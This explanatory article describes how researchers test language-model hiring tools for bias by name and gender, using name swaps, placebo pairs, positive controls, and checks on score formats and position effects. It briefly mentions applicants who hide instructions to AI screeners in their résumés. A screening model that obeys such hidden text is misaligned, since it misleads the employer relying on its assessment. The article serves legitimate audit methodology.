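# Bias toward certain applicant profiles in language-model hiring recommendations, and how consistent rankings reveal it

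## What a hiring model does and what counts as bias

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce text, including answers to questions. Employers use such models to screen job applicants. They give the model a job posting and one or more applications, and it recommends whom to interview. Its recommendation can depend on things irrelevant to the job, such as an applicant's name or the software that drafted the cover letter. To detect this, researchers mostly use a method that social scientists first used on human employers. They submit applications of equal merit and check whether the responses differ.

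Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary, largely because the surveys question different people. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, an American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. It found that 27% of their organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR, rising to 60% among extra-large organisations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered (a response rate of around 10%), and found that only 18% of firms used AI in any business function. Weighted by employment, the share rises to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Many small firms presumably have no HR professional to answer SHRM's questions, which would explain much of the difference.

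So about a quarter is a fair figure for organisations with HR staff. The share using language models to recommend applicants is at most that, since the figure also counts AI used to schedule interviews and place advertisements. Surveys of individuals give higher figures. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 36.3% of 1,725 respondents used AI for HR purposes at least weekly, but that would include someone who asks a chatbot to polish a job advertisement.

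### The task

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used about the simplest form of the task. They gave each of fourteen models a real entry-level job posting (firm, title, location and date) and one invented candidate with an education, a work history, an age and a name. They told the model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer with one word, yes or no, whether the candidate should advance to a phone screen. The prompt is all the text a model receives, including both the instructions and the materials.

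Other set-ups have the model score an applicant, choose between two or rank many. Some require several outputs at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate a salary for each résumé, list ten suitable jobs in order and write a short rationale. Every model gave higher average salary estimates to male versions of the same résumé, while the job lists differed only slightly in the kind of work they offered. Looking at the job lists alone would have suggested less bias.

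An applicant profile is everything the model sees about an applicant: skills, experience and school, but also name, signals of age and writing style. The model receives all of this as text, and nothing in that format separates what should count from what should not. The employer's rules may be written in the same ordinary language, and some applicants have exploited this by hiding instructions to AI screeners in their résumés. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of such systems, defines the screener's job as assessing job-relevant evidence consistently under the organisation's rules. A model that always ranked applicants called Greg first would be consistent, but it would be basing its rankings on something irrelevant to the job.

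Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At zero, the model picks the most probable next piece of text at every step, and at higher settings it sometimes picks a less probable one. Gao and colleagues set it to zero so that each decision would be repeatable. Identical requests can still return different outputs, as Keita and colleagues note from earlier work, so a tester should send some prompts more than once before interpreting a changed answer.

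A model's lean toward certain applicants may also come from post-training, which teaches a model that has already learned to predict text to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. A model might pick up employers' habits from the text it learned from, or it might acquire a different lean, even an opposite one, when its developer later trains it to treat people fairly. Gao and colleagues hypothesize that changes in post-training explain why newer models in their audit lean differently from the oldest one, but they did not test any model before and after post-training.

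### Preference and bias

In this field, a preference is a model's systematic tendency to favor one kind of profile, whatever the cause and whether or not it can be justified. A model that ranks experienced nurses first for a nursing job has a preference that the hospital wants. A bias is a preference that comes from an attribute irrelevant to the job. The same model is biased if it reorders equally qualified nurses when their names change.

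Bias in this sense has no fixed direction. A lean toward Black applicants over equally qualified white ones counts just as the reverse does. Nor does it need a social group as its object: a model that favours one style of cover letter, for a job that involves no writing, is biased too. (The law draws its own and narrower lines around particular groups.)

Some details on a résumé are harder to classify than the nurse's experience, which is relevant to the job, or the nurse's name, which is not. A degree from a prestigious school may indicate ability or parents who could pay for it. A career gap may mean stale skills or a sick child. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used gaps as one criterion when they sorted résumés into stronger and weaker ones for a test of American employers, though they admitted that the sorting was subjective.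 Of the weaker résumés, 56% had a work-history gap of at least six months, against 34% of the stronger ones. They also gave applicants addresses at random, and found that employers called back more often when the address was in a wealthier neighbourhood. An employer might have a reason to care how far someone commutes, but it is much harder to see how the neighbours' income could be a qualification.

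The employer has to decide whether a career gap should count for a particular job, because no experiment can settle that. The employer also has to write the decision down before the test begins, because someone who waits for the results can describe almost any ranking as based on merit.

### Two experiments on human employers

Ordinary employment data cannot show whether employers treat equal applicants equally. Employers see much about applicants that researchers do not, so a difference in outcomes between two groups may always reflect something missing from the data. Researchers tried sending pairs of trained actors to interviews, but two people are never identical, and the actors knew what the study was about. In a correspondence experiment, researchers avoid both problems by sending otherwise equal written applications that differ in a signal of identity and comparing the responses.

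Bertrand and Mullainathan ran their résumé experiment in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. They took real résumés from job sites, removed the names and swapped details between the two cities so that no actual job seeker was recognisable. They used Massachusetts birth records to find names much more common among one race than the other, then asked 30 people about each name and dropped those that did not suggest the intended race, such as Maurice and Jerome. They sent four résumés to most advertisements, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one from each pair to carry a distinctively Black name. Because the names were assigned at random, the two groups of résumés had nearly identical qualifications, with an average of 7.86 years of experience under white names and 7.83 under Black ones.

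The researchers sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The callback gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of applicants who advance, was therefore 3.2 percentage points. A better résumé also helped white applicants more. Their callback rate rose from 8.5% to 10.8% with a stronger résumé, while the rate for Black applicants rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The name seems to have affected how much employers rewarded a better résumé, which a test using résumés of only one quality would have missed.

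Most later work shares the limits of this design. It measures callbacks rather than hires, and some employers may not have noticed the names. A name can also suggest social class as well as race, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of the mothers who typically chose it.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) was the larger successor. The earlier study used whatever jobs the Sunday newspapers advertised, while Kline and colleagues repeatedly applied to the same 108 large companies, aiming for 125 entry-level jobs at each, every one in a different county. They planned to send each job eight applications in four pairs, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in every pair, and varied sex, age and several other signals at random. In total, they sent 83,643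 applications and counted any attempt by the employer to make contact within 30 days.

Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Kline and colleagues estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points after holding the other characteristics of the applications constant. This gap is 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in Bertrand and Mullainathan's earlier study. The two gaps are much closer in percentage points, and the proportions differ mostly because applicants in the later study heard back far more often.

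Studies of language models cite two versions of this number. Keita and colleagues give the gap as 2.1 points, while Gao and colleagues give 1.6 and describe it as the gap within the same employer and occupation. The original study supports 2.1, which appears in its abstract and main regression. It reports 1.6 for other quantities, such as the penalty for white applicants who listed an LGBTQ school club. Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and wrote that this exceeds the human figure, but the model's gap is about the same as the employers' if the human figure is 2.1.

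The return visits made it possible to look at each company separately. The racial gap varied a good deal between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, but these differences cancelled out, so men and women heard back equally often across all 108 companies. An average over several language models, or over several occupations within one model, could easily hide bias in the same way.

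Résumés are easier to match when testing models than when testing employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send an employer the same résumé under two names without revealing the test, so they relied on large numbers and random assignment to make the groups equal. A model that receives each application in a separate request cannot compare them, so testers can use résumés that are identical except for the attribute under test.

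### Why a stable order needs an explanation

If a model has to choose between two equally qualified applicants and picks Emily over Lakisha, that single choice is weak evidence of bias, because the model had to pick someone and either was equally good on merit. The same is true of human employers. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers treated Black and white applicants equally for 88% of the advertisements, mostly because they called nobody. They favoured the white applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46. Someone who saw only one of those 46 cases would have concluded that employers were biased against white applicants. The full set of cases is much stronger evidence, since chance would almost never produce a split of 111 to 46.

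A pattern that repeats over time is informative for the same reason. Kline and colleagues found that employers contacted applicants with white names at a higher rate in 12 of the 13 months of their study, and that companies with large gaps in one round of applications tended to have large gaps in the others.

A language model's bias can take the form of a full ranking. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write applications for fifty candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models judge them. The judges' acceptances produced a consistent ranking of the writing models regardless of how well qualified the candidates were, so an applicant's chances depended partly on which model wrote the application.

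If applicants are equal on merit, merit cannot determine their ranking. A model may still rank them, and a few such rankings will sometimes agree by chance, at a rate that testers can calculate. But when the same kind of applicant keeps ranking at the top across many jobs and many repetitions, something other than merit must be the cause.

A stable ranking is evidence of bias only if the applicants are equally qualified. If the résumés with one set of names also mention a slightly better course or a more useful language, the ranking may reflect merit, and the tester has found a flaw in the résumés. A model that chose at random would pass this test because it would never show a stable order, but it would be useless to an employer. Testers therefore have to check separately that the model can tell a stronger applicant from a weaker one.

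A stable ranking is not enough to establish what caused it. Pagan and colleagues traced part of the stable ranking they found to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. Self-preference cannot explain all of it, because the models acting as judges also broadly agreed about writers other than themselves. In other tests, the cause may be the applicant's name, a phrase associated with the name, or which applicant came first in the prompt. The only way to tell these causes apart is to change one while keeping the others fixed.

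## Writing applicants who differ in one thing

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, an audit of chatbots, mentions two earlier studies in which different teams tested the same version of ChatGPT on résumé screening. One found extensive gender and racial bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation. Since the model was the same, the results presumably differ because of the résumés, the prompts or the analysis.

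Researchers write the résumés in three main ways. They put different names on copies of one résumé, assemble résumés at random and add names at random, or change several signs of identity together.

### Swapping the name on identical résumés

In a name swap, the tester copies a résumé and changes only the name. If the model's answers differ by more than its usual random variation, the model is responding to the name. The design needs relatively few résumés because both résumés in each pair list the same qualifications.

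In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 1,700 résumés without names and made four versions of each, for a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man and a white man. They used 100 first names per group and gave everyone the surname Williams, so that only the first name varied. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes other researchers who changed names and pronouns in both résumés and interview transcripts.

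When swapping names changes a model's recommendation, the test doesn't show which of the name's associations caused the change. Keita and colleagues point out that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, and Seshadri and colleagues add age and region. A model that scores Jamal below Greg might be responding to race, social class or both. Testers can check by choosing names associated with different social classes within each racial group. If class explains the gap, a similar gap should appear between two white names associated with different classes.

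Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that how often a name appears in a large body of text also affected which résumés language models selected. A tester who compares a very common white name with a rare Black one therefore changes both the race the name suggests and how common the name is.

Each group needs to be represented by many names. If Emily represents all white women, any peculiarity in how the model treats Emily will look like an effect of race. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names for each combination of race and gender, and used each name on at most 12 résumés. Long lists still need checking for names that appear under both genders. In the lists Seshadri and colleagues used, Bailey is among both the white men and the white women, and Amari is among both the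 Black men and the Black women. One such name in a list of a hundred does little harm, but in a list of five it would noticeably weaken the gender signal.

Finally, otherwise identical résumés look artificial, because real applications don't match word for word. A model that sees both at once might treat the task as a test of fairness. Sending each version in a separate request avoids this, but that doesn't work when the model has to choose between two applicants. For that case, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* used pairs of different résumés, one from a man and one from a woman, and swapped the genders within every pair. A model that picks the same résumé both times is probably following the content, while one that picks the woman both times has changed its choice of résumé because of gender.

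Even a test with separate requests can be too simple to resemble real hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found minimal bias in four models with a basic test of this kind, but substantial bias when the test included realistic context.

### Assigning qualifications and names at random

Instead of using identical résumés, researchers can use a very large number of different ones. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose twenty entry-level jobs and downloaded 1,250 real résumés for each. They split these into work experience, education and skills, then built new résumés by drawing each part at random from the real ones. They gave each new résumé a random name that suggested a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man or a white man. This produced about 361,000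 résumés, divided equally among the four groups, and GPT-3.5 scored each from 0 to 100.

Because the names were assigned at random, as in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, any difference in average scores beyond chance must come from the names, even if no two applicants are equally qualified.

Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. All three gaps were far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. A test of race that ignores gender can easily miss a bias like this. Comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants would have shown a gap of only 0.074 points in favour of white applicants, because Black women scored about 0.16 points above white women while Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, and the two racial gaps partly cancelled.

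GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a gap of 0.3 points out of 100 could mean that about six in every hundred applicants dropped by five points. Some of those drops would put an applicant below a hiring cutoff. An and colleagues calculated what would happen if an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, which was about 35% of applicants. A Black woman would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to advance than a similar white man, and a white woman 1.4 points more likely, while a Black man would be 1.4 points less likely.

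The researchers later added four models to the test: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3-70b, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to their summary in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. The cutoff figures come from GPT-3.5 alone, and newer models have replaced all five, so the numbers are a poor guide to what an employer would see today.

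Random assignment lets testers cover a wide range of qualifications without any pair of résumés looking suspiciously alike, but it has two drawbacks. The groups are equal only on average, so testers can't show that a different name would have changed the result for a particular applicant. Small gaps also take a very large sample to detect. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, meaning that they typically fall about that far from the average. A simple comparison would then need about 11,000 résumés in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Few employers would run a test that large, although adjusting for differences in qualifications reduces the number of résumés needed.

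Drawing the parts separately can also produce careers that nobody would have, such as several senior jobs alongside beginner's skills. An and colleagues admit that their résumés, all in one standard format, were probably simpler and more alike than real ones. Random assignment makes the name independent of the qualifications, but it cannot separate race from the other things a name suggests.

### Changing several cues at once

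Recruiters usually infer an applicant's gender and ethnicity from pronouns, languages, memberships and self-descriptions as well as the name, so Keita and colleagues changed all of these together. They took 2,484 résumés without names from a public collection and wrote twelve versions of each, one male and one female for each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white. They kept the employment history, education and skills the same.

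In one example, a sales assistant appears as Mrs. Nancy Wright (she/her), a "sympathetic" professional and experienced "project director" whose colleagues call her caring and supportive. The same person appears as Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him), a "strong" professional and "business leader". Each version also includes a sentence about affiliations, and sometimes languages, that is identical for men and women in the same group.

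Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every version in two roles. One role was a regular recruiter who often relied on intuition under time pressure and had no training in avoiding bias. The other was a senior HR expert who had more experience, used standard methods and had received fairness training. When the models estimated a salary from the entire profile, their average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. The difference ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the average for the female versions, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

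The senior role did not reliably narrow the salary gap. Keita and colleagues tested its effect fifteen times, with five models and three wordings of the salary question. It significantly narrowed the gap seven times and widened it twice. One wording told the model to use only the name, although the model still received the whole résumé. This instruction increased the gap in eight of the ten combinations, perhaps because it drew attention to the name.

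The other outputs were less clear. The first job listed was managerial more often for the male versions, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. The rationales used more adjectives suggesting warmth for the women and more suggesting assertiveness for the men. But the researchers had put such words in the résumés, and most of the difference came from models repeating them.

The main experiment also could not show what caused the salary gap, because the male and female versions differed in descriptive wording as well as in name, honorific and pronouns. The researchers ran a follow-up with four of the models, using Black and white versions of 300 résumés. They kept the original male and female versions and added two crossed ones. One combined a man's name, honorific and pronouns with the feminine wording, and the other combined a woman's with the masculine wording.

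With all four versions, they could estimate two effects. The identity effect is the average change in salary when the name, honorific and pronouns become male and the wording stays the same. The wording effect is the average change when the wording becomes masculine and the identity stays the same. Apart from rounding, the two add up to the difference between the original male and female versions.

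| Role | Model | Male name, honorific and pronouns | Masculine wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular recruiter | GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| Regular recruiter | DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Regular recruiter | Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Regular recruiter | Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| Senior HR expert | GPT-4o-mini | −0.19%* | +1.49% | +1.29% |
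| Senior HR expert | DeepSeek | +0.45%* | +1.51% | +1.96% |
| Senior HR expert | Llama | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% |
| Senior HR expert | Mistral | +0.47%* | +2.85% | +3.32% |

*Changes in estimated salary found by Keita and colleagues, as a share of the average for the original female versions. An asterisk marks an effect that could be chance.*

The masculine wording raised the salary in all eight cases, while the male identity clearly did so in only four. In those four, identity accounted for 32% to 59% of the total gap. For GPT-4o-mini, the name, honorific and pronouns had no clear effect.

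Some of the gap in the main result may come from wording that is relevant to the job. The men's leadership phrases included "senior manager" and "technical lead", while the women's included "team lead" and "people manager", and an employer might reasonably pay a senior manager more than a team lead. To that extent, the gap reflects a difference in apparent seniority that the researchers wrote into the résumés. The identity effect is better evidence of gender bias because the descriptions are the same in that comparison.

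An employer who removes names and pronouns from applications still leaves wording that can reveal gender. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers may infer gender from other signals when the name is missing. If women tend to describe themselves as supportive and men as decisive, a model that scores decisive language higher will favour men even when names are removed. If self-description doesn't predict performance in the job, this is a bias toward a writing style, and it mostly disadvantages women.

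Racial cues raise the same difficulty. Each group in the study had its own sentence about affiliations, so a difference between two groups could come from the content of the sentence rather than from race. When asked to identify the groups, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the white versions only 8% of the time. In most of the cases they missed, they answered that they could not tell. Comparing Black and white versions was therefore closer to comparing applicants whose race was obvious with applicants whose race was not.

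Seshadri and colleagues had a language model write extra activities to match each applicant's race and gender, but in one of their published examples the activities accidentally differ in merit too. Latoya Williams mentors at Black Girls Code and joined a computing group for women. Heather Williams mentors at Girls Who Code and co-founded a club for women in technology. Founding a club suggests more initiative than joining one, so an employer could prefer Heather for a reason unrelated to race. Testers who add activities should give every version the same rank, duties and length of service, and change only the community it serves.

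Changing several cues at once is a good way to find out whether a model treats realistic applicants differently. To show which cue is responsible, the tester also has to test every combination of cues. Each added cue doubles the number of versions, so five cues need thirty-two. Someone also has to think of each cue beforehand, unless a program generates the changes.

### Control pairs

When changing the name on an application changes a model's recommendation, the tester still needs to know whether some other small change would have done the same. The simplest check is to send the same prompt twice. Keita and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini on eight résumés, because the job lists for male and female versions had seemed very different. They measured overlap as the number of jobs on both lists divided by the number of distinct jobs across the two. For the top five jobs, the average overlap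 was 0.517 between two answers to the same prompt and 0.527 between answers to the male and female versions. In this small check, changing the gender made the lists no more different than repeating the prompt did.

The résumés in a placebo pair differ in a way that should not matter. Seshadri and colleagues used placebos to test embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Employers can use these models to find the résumés most similar to a job posting. The researchers recorded which résumés ranked in the top five, edited them and counted how many dropped out. When they changed the name to one associated with another race or gender, an average of 46% dropped out.

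Much of what looked like severe discrimination by race or gender was a general sensitivity to small changes in the text. Replacing a name with another from the same group, such as one white woman's name with another's, had an effect very similar to that of changing the group. So did some changes that involved no name, such as replacing ten characters with ones from neighbouring keys, to imitate typing errors, or replacing the line breaks with spaces. With one model, mistral-embed, the change in spacing alone pushed 73% of the résumés out of the top five.

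An unstable model can also favour one group, so a placebo does not rule out bias. When the researchers changed men's names to women's, mistral-embed dropped 63% of the top-five résumés. When they changed women's names to men's, it dropped only 28%. Random instability should affect both changes about equally. Testers should therefore compare the name swap with the placebo on both how often the verdict changes and whether the changes mostly favour one group.

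The placebo has to suit the task. Typing errors are a reasonable choice for a system that only measures similarity, but a model that judges applicants might justifiably treat them as a sign of carelessness, so it is safer to swap in another name from the same group or change the line breaks.

A test may find no bias only because the model ignored most of the résumé. To check for this, the tester includes a positive control, which is a pair with a known difference, such as a qualified applicant and an unqualified one, and sees whether the model responds to it. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, used such a control to confirm that the models recognised real differences in quality. The audit then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and adding language about cultural fit. Bias by race and gender was very small and stayed small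 throughout, which is more convincing than a single test that finds none.

The same audit did find a preference for applicants who appeared more experienced. Most of it came from how the résumés were built, but it could have been mistaken for a bias against young applicants, because an earlier graduation date also leaves room for a longer career. A tester who wants to study age has to change the dates without adding relevant experience.

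A large difference in quality is a weak positive control if the bias in question is small. A model's response to five missing years of experience shows that it uses the résumé, but the test may still have too few applicants to detect a gap of one or two percentage points. Researchers can make the known difference small as well, or they can tell the model in a separate trial to add two points for one group of names and check whether the analysis finds them. A full set of résumés with a known order of merit tests the model's judgment more thoroughly.

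### Four versions for one job

Suppose a building-supplies company is hiring an accounts payable clerk. It asks for two years of experience processing invoices and a good knowledge of Excel. The tester writes one résumé with an associate degree in accounting, Excel skills and four years of work, then makes four versions with the same layout and dates.

| Version | Name | Four years of work | Purpose |
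|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allison Williams | Processing supplier invoices | Starting point |
| B | Tanisha Williams | Processing supplier invoices | Name swap |
| C | Kristen Williams | Processing supplier invoices | Placebo |
| D | Allison Williams | Four months processing supplier invoices, the rest as a shop cashier | Positive control |

Version D has the same total length of employment as the others, so it adds no career gap and does not make the applicant look younger. It differs only in experience the employer asked for.

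The tester sends each version several times, in separate requests, and asks for a score from 0 to 100. Suppose the averages are 82 for A, 79 for B, 79 for C and 55 for D. The missing experience lowered D's score. Tanisha scored three points below Allison, but so did Kristen, so this set contains no evidence of racial bias. If Kristen had scored 82, the tester would have reason to look more closely at Tanisha's lower score. If D had also scored 82, the tester would have to find out why the missing experience made no difference before interpreting any of the other scores.

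One set shows only how the model treats these names on this résumé. The tester should write many more sets, with different names and different work histories for the same job. In half of them, A and C should have Black names and B a white one. Otherwise every placebo would compare two white names, and the tester couldn't measure how much the scores vary between two Black names.

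## Choosing how the model gives its verdict

The tester in the last example asked for a score. An employer could also ask the model whether to interview Tanisha, what grade from 1 to 5 to give her, which requirements she meets, whether she is stronger than Allison, or where she ranks among several applicants. The answers don't always agree, even with the same model and résumés, so a test may find a bias with one question and none with another.

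### Judging applicants one at a time

A yes-or-no verdict most closely matches what happens to an applicant, and the tester can calculate a callback gap directly from it. But the verdict changes only when an applicant crosses the model's threshold for an interview. A model could rate every applicant with a certain kind of name slightly lower and still recommend interviewing all of them, because they were well above the threshold.

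Roy, Majumdar and Deb compared six forms of verdict in the first experiment of *Can AI Judge You?*. They took 14 job descriptions from India and had a language model write a résumé for each that met the requirements and nothing more. They removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, which gave 15 versions per job and 210 résumés in all. Experts from the relevant fields agreed with the intended order of merit in 79.6% of 186 judgments. Four models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) judged each résumé 20 times at temperature zero.

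The 14 jobs and four models make 56 combinations. The table shows the share of them in which the average verdict moved in the right direction, which is down for a removal and up for an addition.

| Change to the résumé | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One required qualification removed | 32% | 70% | 86% |
| Three required qualifications removed | 54% | 84% | 98% |
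| One preferred qualification added | 11% | 29% | 79% |
| Three preferred qualifications added | 11% | 34% | 91% |

Scores changed in the expected direction most often, though this measure overstates their advantage a little. Any drop in the average counts, however small, so a score that varied at random would move in the right direction about half the time, while a yes that never changed would count as a failure every time. The low yes-or-no figures for added qualifications are also less worrying because an applicant who already meets every requirement may already have a yes. The results for removed qualifications are more worrying because, even after an applicant lost three required qualifications, the yes-or-no verdict became less favourable in only about half of the combinations.

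For one of the jobs, a software engineer position, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0, the version without three required qualifications 59.5, and the version with three extra qualifications 81.2. It shortlisted all three every time, so a tester who asked only for a yes or no would have found no difference between them.

Scores can also show how much each qualification affects a model's assessment. For the same engineering job, removing the evidence of database skills lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by about 20 points, while removing the evidence of automated testing lowered it by about 4.

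An employer who uses scores still has to choose a cutoff. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no verdicts ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 therefore usually meant yes from MiniMax-M3 and no from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer who changes models but keeps the old cutoff may unintentionally change who gets an interview.

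Grades fall between the other two. A five-point grade is easy to read, but many applicants will get the same grade, and rounding will hide a small bias against some of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was an exception, because its grades revealed a single missing requirement in 13 of the 14 jobs and its scores in only 11.

With a checklist, the model marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, and the employer decides what to do with the answers. This makes mistakes easier to trace, because if changing a name changes the verdict, the tester can see which item changed with it. But the employer still depends on the model to read the résumé correctly. All four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but the share of removed qualifications they noticed ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. A tester using a checklist should therefore check whether the model overlooks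 missing qualifications more often for one group than for another.

Roy and colleagues also tested names, using verdicts on single résumés. They made 80 versions of each résumé with Indian names. Some surnames were associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, and others were not. They found no significant link between the type of surname and the model's verdicts, but some individual scores differed sharply. With two qualifications missing, GPT-OSS-120B gave Pooja Nadar 55 and Pooja Duraisamy 78, although both had scored 85 with the full résumé. The researchers chose such cases after seeing the results, and in others the applicant with the protected-group surname scored higher, so the cases are better evidence of instability than of caste bias.

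A parallel test used 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. It found 29 significant differences between groups in Nemotron-3-Ultra and none in the other three models. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's introduction reports little or no bias in any of the models, which understates the bias in Nemotron-3-Ultra.

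### Choosing between two applicants

In a pairwise choice, the model reads two applications and picks the stronger one. When the two are otherwise close, a very small bias can decide the result, so this method can reveal biases too small to change a grade. The tester can't tell how large the bias is, because a slight preference and a strong one produce the same answer.

The largest hiring experiment of this kind, David Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of résumés for 70 professions and swapped the male and female names within each pair. The models chose the applicant with the female name in 56.9% of 30,800 requests, and all 22 models favored female names. Adding a line that stated each applicant's gender raised the female share to 58.9%. When neutral labels replaced the names, and each label stood for men and women equally often, the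 preference disappeared, so the names caused it.

Rozado then had the models score the same résumés separately, from 1 to 10. The résumés with female names still scored higher on average, but only by 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant gap. That is a little odd, because each model scored about 1,400 pairs, and a gap of that size spread evenly across the models should have been significant in most of them. If scores varied smoothly, a gap of 0.09 would put the woman ahead in about 53 of every 100 pairs, compared with about 57 when the models chose directly. Scoring reduced the preference for female names but did not quite remove it. The ten-point scale probably helped, because a model that would narrowly prefer one applicant can still give both an 8.

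Scoring sometimes produces a larger gap. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, five models scored identical résumés 0.219 standard deviations higher under women's names, more than twice the gap Rozado found. The difference was significant for four of the five models. An and colleagues' experiment with random résumés also found higher scores for women. An employer therefore can't assume that a tool is fair just because it scores each applicant alone.

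### Position effects

A position effect is a tendency to choose an applicant because of where they appear in the prompt. In Rozado's hiring experiment, it was larger than the effect of gender. The models chose the first of the two applicants 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models significantly favoured the first. The position effect can't explain the models' lean toward women, because swapping the names put each gender first equally often. If anything, it made the lean look smaller, since a model that always picked the first applicant would choose men and women equally often.

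The four models in *Can AI Judge You?* had the opposite tendency. When they compared a stronger résumé with a weaker one, they picked the stronger more often if it came second, "58% more" for Nemotron-3-Ultra and "45% more" for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points, but it does report that both models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. If Nemotron-3-Ultra's rate was 40%, a relative increase of 58% would bring it to 63%, while an increase of 58 percentage points would bring it to 98%.

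Roy and colleagues infer that the weaker résumé was actually more likely to win when it came second. The models could also declare a tie, so this is true only if ties were rare.

Ranked lists had the same problem. A ranked list gives the tester several comparisons from one request, but each applicant's result depends on who else is listed and in what order. The researchers showed the models four applicants in all 24 possible orders. The strongest applicant was most likely to win when listed last, and their chances fell as they moved toward the top of the list.

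Studies may disagree about the direction partly because some used stronger applicants than others. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) gave three older models pairs of similar résumés at four levels of quality. The models tended to pick the first applicant when both were strong and the second when both were weak, though the level at which the preference switched differed between models. This might help explain the results above, since many résumés in *Can AI Judge You?* barely met the requirements or fell short of them, but nobody has tested the explanation on those models.

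The layout of the prompt can also affect the verdict. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of news articles. They put the article before the summaries in some prompts and after them in others. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the models favoured whichever summary was next to the article. In a hiring prompt, a model might similarly favour the applicant placed next to the job posting, and a tester can check this by moving the posting.

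The wording of the question can also change the verdict. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), written for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, had twenty models choose between two people in 24 situations. When the choice was a benefit, such as a promotion, the models picked the person listed first 57.2% of the time and the woman 56.4% of the time. When it was a harm, such as a layoff, the effect of order mostly disappeared and the models picked the man 51.3% of the time. If the models generally preferred women, they should have picked men for the harms much more often.

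The labels given to candidates can also affect the model's choice. When Rozado replaced the names in the hiring experiment with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, even though each label came first equally often. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes a preference for a place in a list of applicants from a preference for an identifying label.

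Testers can correct for a position effect by repeating the request with the order reversed. If the two résumés differ in content, reversing the order and swapping the names are separate changes, so covering every combination takes four requests. If the tester makes only two requests, swapping the names but keeping the order, a model that picks the same résumé both times may be responding to its content or to its place in the prompt. Longer lists have too many possible orders to test them all (ten applicants have more than 3.6 million), so testers use a smaller set in which every applicant appears in every place equally often.

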